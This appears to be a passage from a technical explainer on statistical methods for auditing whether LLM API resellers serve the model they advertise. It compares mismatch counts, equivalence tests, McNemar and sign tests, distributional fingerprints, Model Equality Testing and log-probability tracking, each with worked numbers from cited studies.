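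A small pilot can also show which comparisons need many queries. Zhang, Zhang and Qin used up to four replies per audit to predict how many queries IRIS would need for each pair of models. With an average of about nine queries, query budgets based on the pilot reached the target reliability for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number.

### Sending the same probes again

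An auditor with 100 probes might send them to the suspect five times and count 500 answers. Suppose the suspect mismatches on the same 16 probes every time, and the null bound is 12.6%. One run gives a p-value of 0.19. Pooling all five gives 80 mismatches in 500 and a p-value of about 0.015, although the auditor has learned only that the suspect repeats its answers. If an honest reseller's hardware changes a few nearly tied answers, it may change the same ones in every run, and pooling then counts each of those mismatches five times.

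How much evidence a repeated run adds depends on the question being asked. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3. About 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. For the median model, five runs of one problem gave about as much evidence about performance on new problems as 1.3 independent problems would. Unlimited repetition would narrow that model's confidence interval by only 14%. Treating all 495 results as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should be.

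The same pooled interval was about twice as wide as necessary for a model's average on those particular 99 problems. Repeats measure that kind of average well, so extra self-tests are useful for estimating how often the reference disagrees with itself on this particular set. But the audit is meant to detect differences beyond this set, and repeats don't help with that, because a substitute that happens to agree with the reference on these 100 probes will keep agreeing however often the auditor asks.

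*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar limit when models rated the same item repeatedly. If the correlation between ratings is ρ, the design-effect formula implies that they are worth at most 1/ρ independent ratings. Even for the model whose ratings were least correlated, ten ratings were worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of ratings could be worth more than two.

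Questions that differ only in detail can provide less information than the same number of distinct questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) compared sets of 100 mathematics problems generated from templates, which keep the wording and change details such as the numbers. The standard deviation of a model's score from one set to another was 2.65 percentage points when the sets used 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they used ten templates with ten variants of each. An auditor who adds ten questions about the same compound to a small probe set should expect far less than ten times the information that one such question would give.

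### Passing the audit doesn't show that two models are the same

With a small probe set, KBF can label two models "same" even when they differ a lot. A flagship model served as GPT-4.1-nano could mismatch on 23 of 109 probes and still pass, though the 95% upper bound on its mismatch rate would be about 29%.

Larger probe sets leave less room for undetected differences, but a "pass" label still doesn't distinguish strong evidence from weak. In the field audit, GPT-5.4 on Platform 5 passed with mismatches on 1.6% of probes, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 on Platform 1 also passed, with mismatches on 8.3% of probes and an upper bound of about 11%.

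A test that finds no difference between two models may have had too few questions to find one. People overlook this when they compare compressed models with the originals. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None used a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin m, the lowest mismatch rate that would be unacceptable. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's rate is m or higher, and the auditor rejects it if

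P(X ≤ k) ≤ 0.05, where X is binomial with n trials and rate m

This is the same as requiring the suspect's one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound to be no higher than m. Rejecting the null hypothesis now counts in the endpoint's favor, and under the binomial model a suspect whose true mismatch rate is at or above the margin passes at most 5% of the time. Singh uses two one-sided tests because a compressed model's accuracy can be higher or lower than the original's, but one test is enough here because a mismatch rate can only be too high.

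The next table gives the smallest probe set on which an honest endpoint would pass at least 80% of the time, along with the most mismatches allowed for a pass.

| Margin | Honest endpoint's true rate is 2% | Honest endpoint's true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 probes, at most 1 mismatch | 30 probes, at most 2 mismatches |
| 10% | 61 probes, at most 2 mismatches | 179 probes, at most 11 mismatches |
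| 5% | 234 probes, at most 6 mismatches | Not possible |

The last cell has no numbers because no test can show that a rate of 5% is below 5%. As the margin approaches the honest rate, the required sample size rises steeply. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, tabulates the same kind of test for a true rate of 5%. It takes 598 observations to show that the rate is below 7.5%, and 3,330 to show that it is below 6%. When the margin is a distance from zero difference, as in Singh's work, halving it quadruples the required sample size. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, Singh estimates that a margin of two percentage points of accuracy requires 2,164 questions and a margin of one point requires 8,656.

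An auditor can run both tests and report one of three results: different, equivalent within the margin, or inconclusive. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses a similar scheme for compressed models, with a margin of three points of accuracy. Every result for an individual model was inconclusive, and the 8-bit versions fell within the margin only after three models were pooled. With large probe sets, a suspect can be both detectably different and within the margin. This can happen if its true rate is 7%, the null bound is 4% and the margin is 10%. The auditor should then report both findings.

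The margin should be below the mismatch rates of the substitutes the auditor wants to rule out. For GPT-4.1-nano, a margin of 15% would exclude the flagship models, which mismatched on at least 17% of its probes. With the existing 109 probes, an endpoint would pass if it had at most nine mismatches. If the genuine model's true rate is the 7.3% seen in its self-test, it would pass about 72% of the time, while a flagship with a rate of 17% would pass less than 1% of the time. An auditor can therefore often use this set to clear a genuine endpoint, but the set is too small to support an accusation that an endpoint is serving a flagship. Failing the test does not show that an endpoint is dishonest, because a genuine one with a 7.3% mismatch rate would also fail more than a quarter of the time.

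*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) uses this kind of bound to decide when a compressed medical model may replace the original. The models accept or reject findings extracted from patients' records. The compressed model handles only those groups of decisions for which the upper bound on its disagreement with the original is at or below a target, such as 5%. The original handles the rest.

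Two of the 11 models had too few reject decisions to meet the 5% target, so the original had to handle all of those decisions. Lazem and Teahan also found that a bound on all decisions together can hide a high disagreement rate in one group. One model met the 5% target overall but disagreed with the original on 17.4% of the decisions it marked as rejections. KBF's probes come from 15 subjects, so an endpoint could pass an equivalence test overall and still differ widely on one subject. A set of 200 probes has only about 13 per subject, and 13 matches out of 13 still leave a 95% upper bound of 21% on the disagreement rate for that subject.

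## Tests that use more than the mismatch total

KBF's binomial test uses only the number of mismatches. It doesn't account for which probes mismatched, whether the mismatches came in the same request, or how often an endpoint would give each answer if asked many times. Tests that use this information can detect smaller differences between models, but most also detect harmless differences.

### Comparing two runs probe by probe

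The self-test and the audit use the same probes, so the auditor can pair the results. Let b be the number of probes that matched in the self-test and mismatched in the audit, and let c be the number that did the reverse. *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only these two counts.

Suppose the suspect is honest and probe i mismatches with probability pᵢ in either run. The probability that it matches in the self-test and mismatches in the audit is (1 − pᵢ) × pᵢ. The probability of the reverse is pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ), which is the same. A probe whose result changed is therefore equally likely to have changed in either direction, whatever its own mismatch rate. If the probes are independent, b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The exact one-sided p-value is

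P(X ≥ b), where X is binomial with b + c trials and rate 1/2

Suppose a suspect mismatches on ten of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 224 probes, after a self-test with three mismatches. KBF's p-value is 0.53 whichever probes they are, but McNemar's depends on the overlap:

| The suspect's ten mismatches | b | c | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include all three from the self-test | 7 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Include none of the three | 10 | 3 | 0.046 |

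The unknown mismatch rates cancel out, so the auditor doesn't need a null bound. Probes that mismatch in both runs drop out of the calculation instead of adding noise. But the null hypothesis is now that the two endpoints have exactly equal rates, so the test loses KBF's accidental tolerance for an honest reseller whose hardware differs slightly. It also can't reject at the 5% level unless at least five probes change, because even four heads in four fair coin tosses has a probability of 6.25%.

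### Testing whether a model got worse

Kübler and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether a faster or compressed version of a model has lost accuracy. They score each answer as right or wrong instead of comparing it with a recorded answer. In their test, b is the number of questions that only the original model answered correctly, and c is the number that only the modified version did.

One modified version of Llama 3.1 8B used 8-bit numbers for its attention calculations and for the stored results it reuses from earlier tokens. On 25,282 questions, its accuracy was 0.79 percentage points below the original's 42.43%. Only the original was right on 1,241 questions, and only the modified version was right on 1,042. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0000169. Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a p-value of about 0.04.

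The two versions scored the same on each of the other 22,999 questions, so those questions cancel out of the difference between the totals. If Kübler and colleagues had left them out, the drop in accuracy would have looked like nearly nine points instead of 0.79, but b, c and the p-value would have been the same.

An evaluator can therefore save money by removing questions whose scores are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times at temperature 0.3 on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. The remaining questions accounted for 89% of the score changes that the 8-bit version produced. KBF's stability filter instead removes the unstable questions, because KBF needs questions that the reference answers consistently.

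A one-sided test for lower accuracy can miss large changes in behavior because gains in correct answers can offset losses. Another compressed version of the same Llama model, with 8-bit weights and calculations, lost 1,095 correct answers and gained 1,106. Its score changed on 8.7% of questions, compared with 1.3% to 2.8% after harmless changes in serving, but the p-value was 0.60. The test correctly found no evidence of lower accuracy, the only change it was designed to detect.

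In a KBF audit, a substitute is less likely to go undetected in this way. Sonnet mismatched on only three probes in its self-test, so c can't exceed three, and a substitute that mismatches on dozens of probes will have a much larger b.

Pooling all the questions can also hide a loss in one subject. A third version, which stored only its weights in 8 bits, lost 0.11 points overall (p = 0.21). But on the science questions of GPQA, 17 answers went from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. Kübler and colleagues also run a test based on the benchmark with the clearest drop, using simulation to correct for picking the worst of six. Its p-value for this version is 0.014. They flag a model if any of three tests gives a p-value below 5%, which could raise the false-positive rate to 15%, but 0.014 would pass a Bonferroni correction for the three tests.

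### Two verdicts on nine compressed backends

KBF's rule flagged none of the nine compressed backends mentioned earlier, five of which served GLM-4.7 and four DeepSeek-V3.2. Fang and colleagues also applied McNemar's test to the same answers. It compared each backend with the reference's stored self-test and found a difference at the 5% level for four:

| Backend | Stated precision | McNemar p-value | Holm cut-off for nine tests |
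|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 on Venice | 4-bit | 0.00006 | 0.0056 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 on Novita | 8-bit | 0.005 | 0.0063 |
| GLM-4.7 on DeepInfra | 4-bit | 0.008 | 0.0071 |
| GLM-4.7 on AtlasCloud | 8-bit | 0.035 | 0.0083 |

The published p-values are not corrected for testing nine backends. After the correction in the last column, only the Venice and Novita results remain significant. The five GLM-4.7 comparisons also share one self-test, so an unusually good run of the reference would have made all five backends look worse.

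Whether such a difference should count depends on what the auditor wants to know. A customer who suspects a reseller of swapping in a cheaper model should not want an alarm about an 8-bit copy of the right one, but a researcher who needs to reproduce last month's results might want that alarm. A customer who paid for full precision can legitimately complain about a 4-bit copy, but the test can't prove that precision caused the difference. Novita's stated precision was 8-bit, for example, and another backend with the same label might pass.

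Another reason for caution is that McNemar's test can reject an honest reseller when an auditor uses it on recorded answers. In the accuracy tests, harmless changes in serving had roughly balanced effects, because rounding errors have no particular tendency to make answers worse. When Kübler and colleagues moved the original Llama model to older GPUs, for example, it lost 327 correct answers and gained 363. But KBF measures agreement with answers that the reference gave on its own hardware. Different hardware is more likely to move an answer away from the recorded one than toward it, so an honest reseller may have a larger b than c, and with enough probes the test will reject.

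### When only some requests go to another model

A reseller can save money with less risk by sending only a fraction π of requests to a cheaper model. If the real model has mismatch rate θ and the substitute has rate q, the auditor sees a weighted average:

(1 − π) × θ + π × q

Suppose a reseller of Sonnet sends 10% of requests to a model that mismatches on half the probes. Sonnet's own mismatch rate is 1.3%, so the average is 6.2%, or about 14 mismatches in 224 probes. The critical count is 16, so this reseller would pass more often than not. The reseller's mismatch rate exceeds Sonnet's by π × (q − θ), where π is the share of requests sent to the other model, q is that model's mismatch rate, and θ is Sonnet's. Halving π halves this excess, and the auditor then needs roughly four times as many requests to detect it.

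The total also ignores a useful clue. KBF sends up to ten probes per request, and if the reseller chooses a model once per request, the extra mismatches come in clusters. Fang and colleagues use these clusters in a separate test:

1. Keep only the probes that the reference matched in its self-test, grouped by request as before.
2. Query the reference again and record the share of mismatches in each request.
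3. Send the same requests to the suspect and record the same shares.
4. Count the requests in which the suspect's share is higher than the reference's and those in which it is lower, and ignore ties.

For an honest endpoint, each untied request is equally likely to differ in either direction, so the p-value comes from the same coin-toss calculation as in McNemar's test. This is called a *sign test*. Like the earlier test that scored whole requests, it remains valid no matter how answers within a request affect each other.

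The drawback is a much smaller sample. The test can reject only if at least five requests differ in the same direction. In an audit of 23 requests, even if every substituted request had more mismatches than the reference and every honest one tied, the reseller would have to divert about 36% of requests for the test to detect the substitution 95% of the time.

A second round of queries to the suspect helps by giving each request three records, one from the reference and two from the suspect. The test adds up the signs of both comparisons with the reference. The two signs aren't independent, because they share the reference's record, so the test compares the total with the totals it would get if any of the three records in each request could equally well have been the reference's. Three requests in which both suspect records are worse than the reference's are now enough to reject the hypothesis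 that the models behave the same, if the other requests tie. The probability of that result under the hypothesis is (1/3)³, or 3.7%.

Fang and colleagues tried the test on eight pairs of models. The table shows the smallest diverted fraction that the test detected at least 95% of the time.

| Advertised model and substitute | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, served as Kimi-K2 | 34% | 23% |
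| Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as GLM-5 | 75% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, served as Kimi-K2 | 35% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4, served as Kimi-K2 | 42% | 34% |
| Four pairs with budget substitutes | 22% to 50% | 15% to 34% |

The 15% in the paper's abstract is the best of the eight results. All eight come from replays of stored answers. In each of 10,000 replays per pair and fraction, a program chose at random which requests to divert and looked up the answers the two models had already given. The results measure the variation caused by random routing, but not how much the models' answers would vary in a new audit. They also can't give a false-positive rate, because with no diverted requests every replay uses the same honest answers.

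If the auditor knows the substitute, they can estimate π by dividing the suspect's excess mismatch rate by the substitute's. For example, if the suspect's mismatch rate is five points above the reference's and the substitute's would be 50 points above it, the estimate is 5/50, or 10%. If the substitute is unknown, the auditor can repeat the calculation for several candidates and report the range, which is useful only if the real substitute is among them. The estimate may be meaningless for ordinary traffic if the reseller recognizes probes or diverts only certain kinds of request.

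### Asking the same question many times

In KBF, the auditor asks each question once, at temperature zero, and uses only the model's preferred answer. An auditor can instead ask one question many times at a higher temperature and compare how often each endpoint gives each answer. For example, two models may both favor 7 when asked for a random number, but one may choose it 60% of the time and the other 40%.

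*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called *distributional fingerprint auditing* (DFA). DFA has five prompts, two in Chinese and three in English, each of which asks the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. The auditor collects 1,000 answers per prompt from the reference once, then 50 per prompt from each suspect, so each audit takes 250 requests. The test counts unreadable answers as a separate category instead of dropping them.

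For each prompt, DFA uses Pearson's chi-squared test. Suppose the reference chose A, B and C 600, 300 and 100 times, and the suspect chose them 20, 20 and 10 times. If both have the same preferences, the combined answers give the best estimate of those preferences and predict counts of about 29.5, 15.2 and 5.2 for the suspect. The test statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over both endpoints and all three choices. Here it is 9.33, which gives an approximate p-value of 0.009. The approximation can be poor for rare answers. An auditor who wants an exact p-value can shuffle the answers between the two endpoints many times and count how often the statistic is at least 9.33.

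DFA then combines the five p-values by the *Cauchy method*. It converts each p-value to tan[π × (0.5 − p)], where π is now the usual 3.14, and averages the results to get T. The combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. The conversion turns a small p-value into a large number, so one very informative prompt can decide the result. If the five p-values are 0.009, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the combined value is about 0.045. Bonferroni, which multiplies the smallest p-value by five, gives nearly the same answer. The Cauchy method does better than Bonferroni when several prompts show a difference, and its approximation remains good for small p-values even if the prompts are not independent.

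In this test, a p-value close to 1 becomes a large negative number and can cancel strong evidence from another prompt. The published algorithm assigns a p-value of exactly 1 when both endpoints give the same single answer every time. If followed literally, it would pass any suspect as long as the test included one such prompt. Capping p-values slightly below 1 limits this effect.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models in all 240 ordered pairs, with 1,000 audits per pair. Honest endpoints had average p-values of about 0.5 to 0.6, while most substitutes had averages between 0.0001 and 0.001. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 served as GLM-5.3, with an average of about 0.005. They also report that more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct for each of four advertised models. Each of these percentages is an average over 15 substitutes and one honest endpoint, so the false-positive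 rate could be as high as 8%.

An audit of one of those four models costs between $0.003 and $0.048. But DFA often rejects a genuine model when its settings change. When Miao and colleagues added instructions, such as to answer directly or in JSON (a structured text format), DeepSeek Flash passed as itself at most 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more robust, passing at least 69% of the time under minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. A customer whose reseller adds its own instructions therefore can't rely on a rejection from this test.

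DFA can also estimate a diverted fraction by finding the mixture of two stored fingerprints that best fits the suspect's answers. In simulations with an even split between two models, the typical error was six percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and less than two with 500. The simulated answers came from the same fingerprints that the estimate used, so errors on real answers would probably be larger.

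### Comparing whole passages of text

Model Equality Testing, the 2024 test by Gao and colleagues, compares longer texts. In its standard form, the auditor asks each endpoint to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and collects about ten continuations of each. With texts of up to 50 tokens, exact repeats are rare, so a table of counts would be almost empty. The test instead measures how similar two continuations are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

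average similarity within the reference's texts + average within the suspect's − 2 × average between the two

The statistic adds the average number of positions at which two texts from the first endpoint agree to the same average for the second endpoint, then subtracts twice the average for texts from different endpoints. If both endpoints have the same distribution, the statistic is zero on average. If two texts from the same endpoint agree at 20 positions on average but texts from different endpoints agree at only 17, it is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. To get a p-value, the auditor can shuffle the texts between the endpoints and recalculate the statistic.

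The test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden statistical watermark. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Unlike DFA, it works with any prompts, so customers can test the kind of writing they need.

Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as legitimate, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. This protects honest providers but reduces the test's power. The statistic also measures the size of a difference. For example, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test's main drawback for auditing resellers is that, as described earlier, it tends to flag honest endpoints with changed settings.

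### Watching for any change at all

Some APIs return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its leading candidates for each token. These carry far more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token of output, and repeat this ten times. They average each candidate's log-probability, compare the averages with earlier ones, and use shuffling to get a p-value. The method could detect a single step of further training in small open models. At GPT-4.1 prices, running it every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

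Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, some for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. They flagged jumps to at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average that were also large in absolute terms. The filter is sensible, but its false-positive rate is unknown, and no provider confirmed a specific change.

The nearly tied prompts described earlier, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, require only the model's text output. To find them, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different first tokens. This search succeeded on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. But with only three new answers, an unchanged model that picks evenly between two tokens will give the same one every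 time in a quarter of checks. The method therefore averages the differences over five prompts. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, it found lasting changes at eight. Together AI, the provider of one of them, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

### Choosing a test

The table compares what each test needs and what it can find. The costs come from different models and dates, so only large cost differences are meaningful.

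| Test | Access and cost | What it can detect | Tolerance of harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF's total count | Text; at most $0.67 per audit of the models priced | Most full substitutions | High: flagged none of 30 honest endpoints with changed settings |
| McNemar's test on KBF answers | Text; no extra queries | Small differences on the same probes | Lower: found differences at four of nine compressed backends |
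| Request-level sign test | Text; one more reference run and one or two suspect runs | Partial substitution, from 15% to 55% of requests with two rounds | Not measured under changed settings |
| DFA | Text at a known temperature; under $0.05 per audit for four models | Nearly all full substitutions | Low for most models |
| Model Equality Testing | Text at a known temperature; under $1 per audit | Full substitution, and often compression or watermarks | Low: flagged 29 of 30 honest endpoints with changed settings |
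| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities; $0.14 a year for hourly checks | A single step of further training | Very low by design |
| Near-tied prompts | Text at temperature zero; $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Often a single step of further training | Very low by design |

None of these tests combines the highest sensitivity with high tolerance, and to some extent none could. A method that detects one step of further training will also detect many hardware changes, because both can shift the model's probabilities by similarly small amounts. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as a cheap alarm that triggers a more thorough investigation. For example, an auditor could check an endpoint every hour with near-tied prompts and run KBF only after an alarm, with new probes and a new self-test, to find out whether the change is large enough to suggest a different model.
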